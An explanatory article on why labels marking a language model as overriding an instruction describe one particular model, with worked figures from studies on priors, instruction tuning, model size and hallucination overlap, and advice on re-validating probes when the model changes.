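# Why labels for overridden instructions are specific to each language model, and how to re-validate detectors when the model changes

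## What is an override, and whose behaviour does its label describe?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token according to probabilities it learned in training. Developers first train it to predict a very large amount of existing text. They then train most models that the public uses on instructions paired with good replies, so that the models do what a user asks, and usually they do. An override is a failure in which the model could have done what the instruction asks but gave its habitual response instead.

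In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave school word problems to five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models, and told each model to return twice the correct answer. If the correct answer is 12, the model should reply 24. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), solved 97% of one set of 180 problems when told simply to answer them. When told to double the answers, it still returned the undoubled answer for about 17% of them.

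Researchers want to predict such failures before the model replies. To do that, they need both examples labelled "overrode the instruction" and examples labelled "followed it". These labels record what one model did, although they are easy to mistake for facts about the prompts because the dataset stores them next to the prompts. They can become false when someone retrains or replaces that model.

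### Four conditions

A model's learned prior is the response that its training makes likely for an input before the instruction comes into play. For a word problem, that is the plain answer. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, built a benchmark of 1,012 questions by turning other habits of this sort upside down: they asked for ten pieces of advice with no list and no paragraph breaks, for sentences with a set number of typing errors, for code without comments. A prompt whose instruction asks for something other than what a given model's prior favours is a conflict item for that model. (A neighbouring problem is the "knowledge conflict" that Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, study, where facts stored in the model contradict a text in the prompt.)

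The label "overrode" is true only if four things hold:

1. The model can do the underlying task.
2. The model can carry out the instruction.
3. The model's learned prior favours a response other than the one that the instruction asks for.
4. The model's output follows the prior.

Condition 1 excludes accidents that look exactly like overrides. For example, a model told to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question may not know the answer and pick the right option by chance. The smallest Qwen3.5 model shows this risk is real. It solved about 9% of the 180 problems under the plain instruction but gave the correct, undoubled answer to about 15% when told to double it. Going by the overlap that Farajidizaji and Raina report, most of that 15% were problems the model had got wrong under the plain instruction. Their main measure, the instruction-following failure rate, excludes such problems.

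They did not test separately whether each model can double a number. This matters little for the 27-billion-parameter model, but it is a reasonable question for a model that fails nine in ten easy word problems. Condition 2 is hard to check in general, because the obvious evidence that a model can follow an instruction is that it follows it, and on the prompt at issue it did not. A simpler prompt that isolates the skill ("double 12") helps, as do repeated runs, since a model that complies in three runs out of ten evidently can follow the instruction. If it never complies, the researcher has to judge whether it can.

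Misreading is another way to fail condition 2. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer fits, and gave them to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. One puzzle concerns a pair of rabbits that are "permanently infertile". A model changed this to temporarily infertile and computed the textbook Fibonacci growth. To separate such cases from plain misunderstanding, Jang and colleagues had a second language model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of working reflected the stated conditions, and they computed accuracy over only the runs that passed. This filter is sensible, but its reliability depends on how accurately the second model judges the working.

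Even after that filter, a wrong answer may not be the habitual one. A model that replies 36 when told to double 12 has failed the instruction without overriding it. Jang and colleagues therefore also compared each paragraph of the model's working with the solutions to the original and altered problems, and measured the share of paragraphs that were closer to the original solution. The accuracy of final answers hardly fell until that share reached roughly 40%. A model can evidently follow the familiar solution for part of its working and still answer correctly, so condition 4 has to be judged by the output.

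Condition 3 requires a separate run without the instruction, to see what the model does. Compliance scores can't replace this run, because they don't show how strong the model's habit is. In the English half of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, one Qwen3 model scored 85 out of 100 on leaving comments out of code and 22 on avoiding conventional formatting. Those scores are consistent with the model having a weak habit of commenting code, or a strong one that it easily drops when instructed.

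### The label has a model in it

All four conditions mention the model, so a notation for the label should mention it too. Write the label as

y(m, x, s)

where m is the model, x is the prompt with its instruction, and s stands for the settings of the run. The value of y is "overrode" or "followed". Where one of the first three conditions fails, or where the output is neither the habitual response nor the requested one, y has no value and the prompt does not belong in that model's dataset. A change of m can therefore do two kinds of damage to a stored set of labels: it can reverse some of them, and it can leave others describing a conflict that no longer exists.

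The settings s include the chat template (the markers that software puts around a user's text to show where it starts and ends), the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), the sampling settings and the reasoning mode. Changing them can change a model's behaviour even when its weights stay the same. On the altered puzzles of Jang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B registered the altered conditions in 84% of runs with reasoning off and 96% with reasoning on. Among the runs that registered them, it was right in 74% with reasoning off and 38% with reasoning on.

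A fixed correction for reasoning mode wouldn't work either, because reasoning improves results in some studies and worsens them in others. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3 models and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 did better on their inverted instructions with reasoning on. The two teams used quite different tasks. Long reasoning gives a model room to return to the familiar version of a famous puzzle, and it may also give it room to check a formatting rule, but neither team isolated the cause.

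Whether a request is "harmful", by contrast, depends on the request and on somebody's standard of harm. People may disagree about the standard, but changing the language model does not change the label. "Harmful" is therefore a prompt label, written h(x) without the model m as an argument, while "refused" and "overrode" are behaviour labels. The two kinds are easy to confuse because a well-behaved model refuses most harmful prompts and accepts most harmless ones, so the "refused" labels nearly match the "harmful" ones.

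Whether a prompt is harmful and whether the model refuses it are separate labels, and they disagree when the model accepts a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used such prompts to show that the two labels also correspond to different things inside the model. It examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads, in three open chat models. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for these prompts grouped mainly by harmfulness. At the last token of the whole input, after the template's closing markers, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused.

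Problem difficulty is a second example of how prompt labels and behaviour labels differ. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used competition mathematics problems with a prompt label, a difficulty score computed from school students' results. The behaviour label was each model's own success rate on the same problems. Predictions from the same activations matched the students' difficulty score much more closely (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Yet predictions of the model's own difficulty were the better guide to where the model would fail. A prompt label is easier to get, remains usable when the model changes and may be easier to predict, so researchers may use it in place of the behaviour label they want. High accuracy on the prompt label is then little assurance that a detector can predict the model's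 behaviour.

### From a rate to a yes or no

So far y has had one value per prompt. But models usually sample, meaning they draw each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they draw the less likely tokens. The same model may therefore override on one run of a prompt and comply on the next. The label reflects an underlying rate, r(m, x, s), which is the probability that a run ends in an override. A researcher who sees k overrides in K runs estimates this rate as k/K.

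Lugoloobi and colleagues do this for success at mathematics and coding, with 5 runs per problem for their largest model and 50 for the smaller ones. They then turn the runs into yes/no labels by several rules, which can give different labels for the same prompt. If a model overrides on a prompt 30% of the time, five runs have about a 16% chance of producing the label "overrode" when the rule requires a majority of runs to be overrides, and about an 83% chance when one is enough. A third option is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so it needs only one run and the label records what happened in that run. None of these rules is wrong, but readers need to know which one a dataset used to interpret its labels.

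Running a prompt ten times instead of five improves the estimate of its override rate only modestly. For a prompt with a true rate of one half, the standard error falls from 22 percentage points to 16. The majority rule also discards the size of the rate. It labels prompts at both 55% and 100% "overrode", but gives prompts at 45% and 55% different labels even though the model behaves almost the same way on them.

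How often does this bite in practice? The best figures concern refusals. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds, on four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received different labels in different runs. For one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen then checked how well smaller samples reproduce the majority label of all 20 runs:

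| Runs per prompt | Agreement with the 20-run majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |

These figures slightly overstate how accurate small samples are, because Larsen drew the samples from the same 20 runs that define the right answer. They also average over many easy prompts, since 68% of prompts got the same label every time. All the disagreement comes from the other 32%, where a single run missed the majority label nearly a quarter of the time and five runs missed it about one time in nine. Conflict items may well include a larger share of prompts whose labels vary between runs than a list of plainly harmful requests does. If so, the table overstates how accurate small samples are for overrides.

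Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. Larsen got five identical replies from Qwen 2.5 7B on only 154 of the 876 prompts, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware. On 9 of those 154, the language model that served as judge gave the identical replies different labels, so some of the noise in a behaviour label comes from the person or model that assigns it.

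### Detectors, and what happens to them when the model changes

A detector is any procedure that predicts an override, whether from the text of the prompt, output probabilities or activations. Detectors that use activations are usually probes, which are small, typically linear classifiers. A linear probe takes the activations h at one layer and one token, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results with a constant: score = w·h + b. Training sets w and b so that prompts labelled "overrode" score high and the others score low.

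Suppose a probe scores seven prompts. The three that the model overrode get 9, 7 and 4, and the four that it followed get 6, 3, 2 and 1. The standard summary is the AUC, the probability that a random override scores above a random non-override. The probe orders 11 of the 3 × 4 = 12 pairs correctly (it puts the 4 below the 6), so the AUC is 11/12, or 0.92, compared with 0.5 for chance. To raise an alarm, the detector also needs a threshold. With a threshold of 5, it catches two of the three overrides, a true-positive rate of 67%, and falsely flags one of the four prompts the model followed, a false-positive rate of 25%. That pair of rates is its operating point. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so adding 10 to every score would leave it at 0.92, but a detector with its threshold still at 5 would flag all seven prompts.

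Probes can predict some kinds of behaviour before a model starts to respond. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes on prompt activations to predict whether a model would decline to answer, break a required output format or respond with low confidence, and which answer it would reach after writing out its reasoning. The probes make a prediction only when their confidence is high. For declining, they made predictions on over 15% of prompts in one dataset and 83% in another, and were right more than 90% of the time. For low-confidence responses, they typically made predictions on around 4% of prompts. They were close to chance at predicting wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, whereas Lugoloobi and colleagues report AUCs between 0.64 and 0.91 for predicting success at mathematics and coding, on other models. Neither team tested overrides.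 Format errors are the closest case, but a model that breaks a format may be unable to produce it, so it is unclear whether condition 2 is met.

Each of these probes is specific to the model that supplied its activations, and that model may later be modified or replaced. A base model has had only the first stage of training, on predicting text. A fine-tune is an existing model that someone has trained further on more examples. A distilled model is trained to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model. A version update is a new release that a developer offers in place of an old one, often without saying what changed. A successor is any model that derives from or replaces the one on which a detector was built.

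A team can apply the old probe unchanged to the successor's activations (a frozen probe) or retrain it on them (a refitted probe). Both refitting a probe and checking a frozen one require labels. If the frozen probe gives the seven prompts the same scores as before, but the successor follows the instruction on the prompt that scored 7 and overrides it on the one that scored 3, testing the probe against the stored labels will still give an AUC of 0.92. When the probe is tested against what the successor actually did, it orders 8 of 12 pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.67.

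## Why does an instruction conflict with one model's training and not another's?

In the example with seven prompts, the successor behaved differently from the old model on two of them. This can happen because the successor's habit on a prompt is stronger or weaker than the old model's, or because the successor gives more or less weight to the instruction. Both depend on training, which differs at least slightly between any two models.

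### An illustration with numbers

Suppose that the learned prior pushes a model towards its habitual response with some strength, that the instruction pushes the other way, and that

log-odds of an override = prior strength − instruction strength

The odds of an override are its probability divided by the probability of compliance, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the difference on the right is d, the override rate is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so a difference of zero gives 50%. The formula is only an illustration, and overrides in real models may well not follow it. The strengths below were not measured.

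Suppose two models receive the same prompt. Model A has a prior strength of 6.0 and an instruction strength of 4.5. The difference of 1.5 gives odds of about 4.5 to 1 in favor of overriding the instruction, so A overrides it on about 82% of runs. Model B has a prior strength of 4.0 and an instruction strength of 5.5. The difference is −1.5, so B overrides the instruction on about 18% of runs. The usual label for this prompt is therefore "overrode" for A and "followed" for B.

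If an update adds 1.0 to model A's instruction strength, the log-odds fall to 0.5 and the override rate to about 62%. Overriding is still the more likely outcome, but the old label is less reliable. A researcher who runs the prompt five times and takes the majority would label it "followed" about 28% of the time, up from about 5% before the update.

The same update affects other prompts quite differently. The override rate drops only from 98% to 95% where the log-odds were 4.0, but from 62% to 38% where they were 0.5, which reverses the majority label. An update that shifts the log-odds equally on every prompt therefore reverses labels mainly where the model was about as likely to override the instruction as to follow it.

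The label alone also doesn't show whether a strong prior or a weak instruction produced it. A prior of 2.0 against an instruction of 0.5 gives the same 82% as a prior of 6.0 against an instruction of 4.5. Only the run without the instruction, which condition 3 already requires, distinguishes the two cases.

The general form of the formula has some support. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) models the log-odds of a behaviour as a starting value plus the evidence in the prompt. The researchers showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example exchanges in which an assistant answered yes/no questions as, say, a narcissist would, then measured the probability the model gave to such answers on new questions. They also changed the starting value directly by adding a vector to the model's activations. Their formula's predictions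 had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results, averaged over five personas. That is a very good fit, but a long run of examples differs from a single instruction that contradicts a habit.

### What was frequent in the pretraining data

The simplest source of a prior is repetition in a model's first training text. Outsiders rarely know what that text contained, so the connection is hard to prove in a commercial model. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this problem by writing all the training text themselves. They trained very small models, most with about 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million short puzzle games. In one puzzle, a key normally opens a chest. If the key fails, it may have jammed, or the lock may have changed so that only a hammer works.

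The models learned to switch from the key to the hammer about as readily as the scripted player in the games, which followed Bayes' rule exactly. Where a rule changed in 5% of cases, the models put 22% of their probability on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two, compared with 21% and 57% under Bayes' rule. Where a rule changed in 30% of cases, they put 67% on the hammer after a single failure. The models were given no instructions and were only weighing a habit against evidence. But because the researchers controlled the frequencies, the experiment shows that frequency produced the habit.

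The effect also appears in a much larger model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, on tasks with one right answer. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025; not the Zhang of *Inverse IFEval*) asked the model to count rows of identical letters. It did well when the answer was a multiple of ten but scored 0% on most other lengths. When they told it to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place, it listed the correct letters, which spell "infidel", but then answered "infield".

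To find where this prior sits in the model, they first had the model guess a decoded word before seeing any code, which gave a ranking of words by prior probability. They then applied the logit lens to real decoding questions. This technique converts a middle layer's activations into word scores as if that layer were the last. For most layers, the scores correlated with the prior on either nearly every question or almost none.

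The prior was quite easy to weaken. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt raised accuracy on forming acronyms from 13% to 46% and on counting from 12% to 49%, though it barely helped with the cipher. Fine-tuning a single layer on a few thousand examples raised accuracy further, to above 99% on acronyms and the cipher and to 72% on counting. The test answers never appeared in the fine-tuning examples, so the model could not have memorised them. Some of the gain may be new skill, since fine-tuning also helped, though less, on tasks such as long multiplication, where no answer is common. On counting, however, the peaks at multiples of ten disappeared, as expected if the prior had lost its influence. Two attempts to remove the prior by editing activations directly brought no significant improvement.

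So a modest fine-tune of Llama 3 can change its behaviour on most of the prompts in a set, and labels from the original model may no longer apply. Fine-tuning doesn't always have such a large effect, however. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could reason from premises that contradicted their stored knowledge. The models scored close to the 50% baseline, and fine-tuning improved their scores only marginally. Knowing that a model has been fine-tuned is therefore not enough to predict what has happened to its priors.

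### Conventions that post-training adds

Post-training is everything that developers do to a model after the first stage of predicting text. Much of it uses example replies, and the people who write them answer correctly, lay out advice in lists, comment their code and spell properly. *Inverse IFEval* bases its eight types of reversed instruction on its team's own work with this kind of data. In one type, the model is given ten trivia questions and told to get exactly five right.

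Models differ a great deal in which conventions they can drop. These are scores out of 100 on three of the eight types, in English:

| Model | Deliberately wrong answers | Unconventional formatting | Code without comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94 | 62 | 86 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 90 | 47 | 80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33 | 72 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 | 30 | 72 |

Claude 4 Opus is much better than GPT-OSS-120B at giving wrong answers on request and much worse at unusual formatting. A single score per model for how strongly it resists instructions could not explain this pattern. The two strengths in the illustration vary with both the model and the type of prompt, so one figure per model would not be enough to correct old labels.

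The language of the prompt also matters. A reasoning version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters scored 58 on giving deliberately wrong answers in English and 95 in Chinese. Ordinary instruction-following tests don't reveal these differences. The non-reasoning version of the same model ranked fifth on IFEval, a standard test of conventional instructions, and fifteenth on reversed instructions.

Most of the models seem able to carry out the instructions they fail to follow. When the team drew 32 replies to each question and kept the best, four of the five models they tried scored around 90 or higher. This is useful evidence for condition 2, that the model can carry out the instruction, although a language model marked the replies and, with 32 chances per question, will have passed some bad ones. The evidence that post-training causes the failures is weaker, because the team relied on their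 experience of how such data looks and did not compare models before and after post-training.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did make that comparison in their puzzle world. They used reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. It made the models more decisive about both persisting with the key and switching to the hammer. For the rules that seldom changed, persisting was the better choice after one failure, and training lowered the probability the models assigned to the hammer from 22% to 10%. After two failures, switching was the better choice, and training raised that probability from 56% to 77%.

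But when the switch had made up 1 in 232 decisions or fewer in the training games, none of 90 training runs learned it, and those runs cut its already tiny probability by a quarter to a half. The models hardly ever tried the hammer, so they rarely earned rewards with it, while they kept earning them with the key.

Between these extremes, the outcome depended largely on chance, and two runs with the same configuration could get opposite results. Across 210 runs at various levels of rarity, 138 didn't learn to switch for any of the nine test rules, 53 learned to switch for all nine, and 19 learned to switch for some of them. These are tiny models playing a game, and large models may behave differently. If they don't, a developer who repeats a training recipe exactly could still get a successor with the opposite habit.

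### How much weight instructions get

Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to do as the user asks. The best evidence suggests that more of it does not reduce overrides on every kind of prompt.

In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) adapted the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. A typical prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The definition makes "forest" the correct answer, but the usual meaning of "doctor" favours "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a neutral word such as "class". For each prompt, Wang subtracted the log-probability of "hospital" from that of "forest". Interference is how much smaller this difference is for the "doctor" prompt than for the control. Wang tested 11 open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on all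 176 items, each phrased four ways.

After controls for size, model family and other factors, the instruction-tuned models showed 0.74 less interference, where model averages ranged from 1.31 to 2.71. But the effect depended on the kind of redefinition. Among the five models with both a base and an instruction-tuned version, interference was lower in the tuned version for four when words were redefined as their opposites ("small" means "big"). It was higher for four when the redefinitions were arbitrary, like the doctor example. In Gemma-2-2B, tuning cut interference from 1.21 to 0.55 for opposites and raised it from 2.05 to 6.33 for arbitrary redefinitions. So the same update can make some conflicts in a model milder and others worse.

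Wang's data also show a limit of the log-odds illustration. If the prior were simply subtracted from the instruction's effect, each extra unit of preference for "hospital" in an ordinary prompt should reduce the lead of "forest" by roughly one unit. The measured reduction was about 0.11, and for opposites there was no clear relation. The definition seems to suppress most of the familiar association. A researcher can therefore use prior strength, measured without the instruction, to guess which items are risky, but can't use it in the formula to calculate an override rate.

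Training for another purpose can also make a model follow instructions less strongly. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that fine-tuning made Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, stay closer to the documents it received but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Shorter replies don't fully explain the drop, which was still considerable among replies of similar length.

Ordinary instruction-tuning data may have a similar side effect. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three such datasets, found few examples in which the reply depends on material the user supplied, and argues that models therefore learn to give the user's text less weight. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites earlier work by Goyal and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on many questions it could already answer made it rely more on stored knowledge.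 These two findings concern supplied texts and stored facts, so they apply to overridden instructions only by analogy. Still, a team that fine-tunes a model on its own customer questions has reason to check the model, even if the team wasn't trying to change how it follows instructions.

### Model size

The experiment by Farajidizaji and Raina isolates the effect of model size better than most, because the five Qwen3.5 models they compared, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, share an architecture and a post-training recipe. The three tasks were to double the answer to a word problem, choose an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, and report the opposite of a text's sentiment. Each task used three datasets and three wordings of the instruction. The models ran with greedy decoding and reasoning off.

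Every reply was marked against the original answer, so under a reversed instruction a "correct" reply is a failure to comply. The main measure is the instruction-following failure rate:

failure rate = (items correct under both instructions) / (items correct under the standard instruction)

The results on RACE-Middle, a set of 1,436 reading-comprehension questions from school exams, show why the denominator leaves out questions that the model can't solve. When told to answer incorrectly, the smallest model still chose the correct option on 69% of all questions. Nearly all of its apparent compliance on the other 31% came from questions it couldn't answer, since it had answered only 70% of the full set correctly without that instruction. Among the questions it could answer, it complied on about 4% and failed on 95.72%. If the denominator included the rest, wrong answers caused by inability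 would count as compliance, and weak models would look better than they are.

Here is the failure rate, in per cent, on four of the nine datasets, averaged over the three wordings:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | RACE-Middle (wrong option) | Rotten Tomatoes (opposite sentiment) | MAWPS (double the answer) | MultiArith (double the answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95.72 | 93.57 | 60.83 | 60.69 |
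| 2 | 97.97 | 84.14 | 24.21 | 21.51 |
| 4 | 80.74 | 36.83 | 25.23 | 19.91 |
| 9 | 25.09 | 49.92 | 4.19 | 5.19 |
| 27 | 4.15 | 8.63 | 5.61 | 17.73 |

On RACE-Middle, the share of solved questions on which the model overrode the instruction falls from 95.72% for the smallest model to 4.15% for the largest. The smallest model solved about 964 of the 1,436 questions and then overrode the instruction on them. The largest solved about 1,365, overrode the instruction on about 57 of them, and followed it on the other 1,308 or so. At least 836 questions must therefore be among both those the smallest model overrode and those the largest followed. So at least about 87% of the questions labelled "overrode" for the smallest model should be labelled "followed" for the largest, although both models belong to one family and the prompts are identical.

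If the smallest model can't carry out an instruction like "answer incorrectly", condition 2 fails and those questions should not have been labeled for that model. The practical result would be much the same, because labels built on the small model would still be wrong for the large one.

Larger models do not always follow instructions more reliably. On MultiArith, a set of 180 word problems, the failure rate rises from 5.19% at 9 billion parameters to 17.73% at 27 billion, or from about 7 problems to about 31. The larger model has more chances to fail because it solves 97% of the problems, against 78% for the smaller one, but this explains only a small part of the increase. On the sentiment task, the 9-billion model did worse than the 4-billion one on two of the three datasets. The two smallest models solved so few MultiArith problems that their failure rates there are not very reliable.

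Wording matters most for mid-sized models. For the 9-billion model on a set of financial news sentences, the failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the three wordings. A spread that wide means the model mostly complied with at least one wording and mostly ignored another. On the same sentences, the deviation was under 3 points for both the smallest and the largest model. This fits the illustration, where a small change in wording greatly changes the override rate if habit and instruction nearly cancel, but has little effect if one of them dominates.

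Comparisons between commercial models are another reason not to rely on size. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tests how well models reason about the effects of policies. On the counter-intuitive cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 73.5% right and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 got 64.8%. These cases set intuition against evidence and didn't instruct the models to go against a habit, and the two models differ in more than size. Still, a team that switches to a bigger model can't assume that its old "overrode" labels will all become "followed".

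### Don't all models have the same priors?

Developers train on much of the same public text, and their example replies follow similar standards. A reader might reasonably object that models should therefore have similar habits, and that a conflict item for one model should be one for most others.

Many of these conflicts are common to different models. Wang found positive average interference in all 11 models, from four families. *Inverse IFEval* reports similar mistakes in models from different companies, such as breaking advice into lists or paragraphs after an instruction not to. A researcher who finds that one model habitually gives the correct multiple-choice option has little need to check whether another model does.

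But two models with the same habit may not both override the instruction. In Wang's doctor example, the familiar meaning reduced the lead of "forest" by about half in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, but "forest" was still some 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", so the model would have followed the definition. In the illustration, two models have the same prior strength of 6.0, but the one with an instruction strength of 4.5 overrides on 82% of runs and the one with 7.0 on 27%. Real models can also differ despite similar training. The training of the Qwen3.5 models probably overlaps more than that of any two rival products, yet most of the RACE-Middle labels changed between the smallest model and the largest.

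How much these habits interfere on a given prompt also varies between models. Across Wang's 704 combinations of item and phrasing, interference was positive for 95% in OLMo-1B and for 61% in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The familiar meaning therefore interfered in only one of the two models on at least a third of the combinations.

Newer and larger models can still differ on the same prompts. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tested phrases with a literal and a figurative sense, where a clue elsewhere in a long text called for the sense that the model would not otherwise choose. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed the clue in 81% of conflicts, and the best result in the comparison was 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro could find the clue 99% of the time, so failure to find it does not explain the gap. (The paper uses "override" to mean that the model follows the clue instead of its prior, the reverse of the usage here.)

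The objection holds best for prompts at the extremes, where the habit overrides the instruction in every model or in none. Labels for those prompts may well still be correct after a change of model. But a detector learns most from prompts on which behaviour varies, and their labels are the least likely to carry over. Because models share priors, an old set of conflict prompts is a sensible starting point for a new model, provided that somebody filters it again according to how the new model behaves.

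## How much do the labels differ between models?

When a researcher reuses one model's conflict items on another model, some items no longer create a conflict because the new model lacks the prior. Others still create a conflict, but their labels change.

The closest direct measurement is of a related failure, in which a model gives a wrong answer to a factual question it is able to answer. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) studied this failure in three open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B). A hallucination is a false statement generated as if it were fact. The three models could answer mostly the same questions, but the ones they got wrong despite being able to answer them were mostly different.

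### How the labels were made

The team used more than 22,000 questions from each of two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. To test a model's knowledge, they showed it three solved examples and then had it answer each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a question as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were. They left out the 3% to 5% of questions in between.

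They then put each known question to the model again with an altered prompt and took one greedy answer. If that answer was wrong, they labelled the question a failure despite knowledge. There were four kinds of altered prompt:

- an instruction to be accurate and factual
- a request in the voice of a character, such as a nervous student
- a story, with spelling mistakes, about a test-taker who needs only half marks
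- three solved examples with wrong answers

Even the instruction to be accurate caused failures on 4% to 12% of known questions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulous. The wrong examples caused failures on 11% to 24%.

The knowledge labels seem fairly sound. When the team changed the solved examples, the temperature or the number of answers, the labels stayed the same for 92% to 94% of questions on average. The team also added an instruction to be accurate despite any problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the failures on known questions, depending on the model and prompt, but at most about 3% of the wrong answers on unknown ones.

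These failures are only analogous to overrides. The model can do the task, so condition 1 holds, but condition 3 fails because no instruction asks the model to go against a habit and its usual answer is correct. The figures that follow therefore don't measure override rates or how much overrides overlap between models. Overrides may well overlap more than these failures do, since many models share the habits behind overrides, whereas a slip from polar bear to Arctic fox may have no common cause.

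### How much the models overlapped

Simhi and colleagues compared models by Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. The sets of questions each model knew had a similarity of about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions. Among questions both models knew, the similarity between their sets of failures was only 0.1 to 0.36.

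A follow-up with the same three models reached similar results. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, dropped the wrong examples and added a group of realistic prompts, which human raters judged to be neutral. Knowledge overlapped at about 0.82 and 0.64 on the two datasets, and failures at 0.09 to 0.16. The highest overlaps in the earlier paper therefore probably came from the wrong examples, which push every model towards error. (The text of *HACK* describes the denominator for failures as all questions that both models know. Its failure rates are too low to produce such scores that way, so the denominator must be the questions on which at least one model failed.)

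The follow-up also tested the knowledge labels by adding to the model's activations a vector that pointed from its wrong answers towards its right ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the failures on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% on unknown ones.

### What chance alone would produce

An overlap of 0.1 looks tiny, but two rare events seldom coincide, so the score for unrelated failures is also tiny. Suppose that two models each fail on a share p of the questions, independently of each other. Both fail on p² of them, and at least one fails on 2p − p². The expected Jaccard similarity is

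p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The expected value is about 0.09 when both models fail on 17% of questions and 0.03 when both fail on 5%. If the models fail at different rates p and q, it is pq / (p + q − pq).

The table applies this correction to both papers. The chance values are calculated here from the published rates.

| What is compared | Expected by chance | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Known questions, two models, TriviaQA | 0.49 | 0.82 |
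| Known questions, two models, Natural Questions | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Failures, two models, character prompts and wrong examples (2024) | 0.02 to 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.36 |
| Failures, two models, milder prompts (2025) | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| Failures, one model, two kinds of milder prompt (2025) | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.29 to 0.47 |

For the milder prompts, even the lowest measured overlap between models is above the highest chance value, so the models share some of their failures. With the wrong examples, the lowest overlaps are weaker evidence of this, because chance alone could give an overlap of 0.13. The chance values use each model's failure rate on everything it knows. Models probably fail less often on questions that both know, which would make the true chance values slightly lower.

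The correction for chance overlap also matters when comparing what the models know. Each model knew about two thirds of the TriviaQA answers but only about a third of the Natural Questions answers. Larger sets overlap more by chance, which explains part of the difference between 0.82 and 0.64.

Suppose that two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 questions and have 25 failures in common. Together they fail on 175 different questions, so the overlap is 25/175, or about 0.14, which is within the range in *HACK*. The labels agree on 850 questions, the 25 that both models got wrong and the 825 that both got right. That is 85% agreement, only slightly more than the 82% expected if the failures were unrelated. Of the 100 questions labelled as failures for the first model, 75 have the wrong label for the second.

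A researcher who wants to reuse failure labels needs to know how many of the failures recur, and overall agreement is a poor measure of that. If two models fail equally often and their failures have similarity J, the share of one model's failures that recur in the other is 2J / (1 + J). The similarity range of 0.09 to 0.16 therefore means that 17% to 28% of failures recur.

Jaccard similarity also mixes up how often models fail with which questions they fail on. It can't exceed the smaller number of failures divided by the larger. On the reading questions in RACE-Middle, the smallest Qwen3.5 model overrode the instruction on about 923 questions and the largest on about 57. Their similarity could be at most 0.06, even if the smallest model had also failed on all of those 57. Any report of overlap therefore needs to include both failure rates.

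### A model's agreement with itself

The upper end of the scale also needs correcting, because a model that doesn't fail on the same prompts every time scores below 1 even against itself. Suppose a model fails half the time on 20% of prompts and never on the rest. In any one run it fails on about 10% of all prompts. Two runs both fail on about 5%, and at least one of them fails on about 15%, so the model's overlap with itself is 0.33. A second model whose failure rate matches the first model's on every prompt would also score 0.33 against it, so a score well below 1 doesn't by itself show that two models behave differently.

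In general, if r is the override rate on a prompt, a model's expected overlap with itself in two independent runs is approximately

(mean of r²) / (2 × mean of r − mean of r²)

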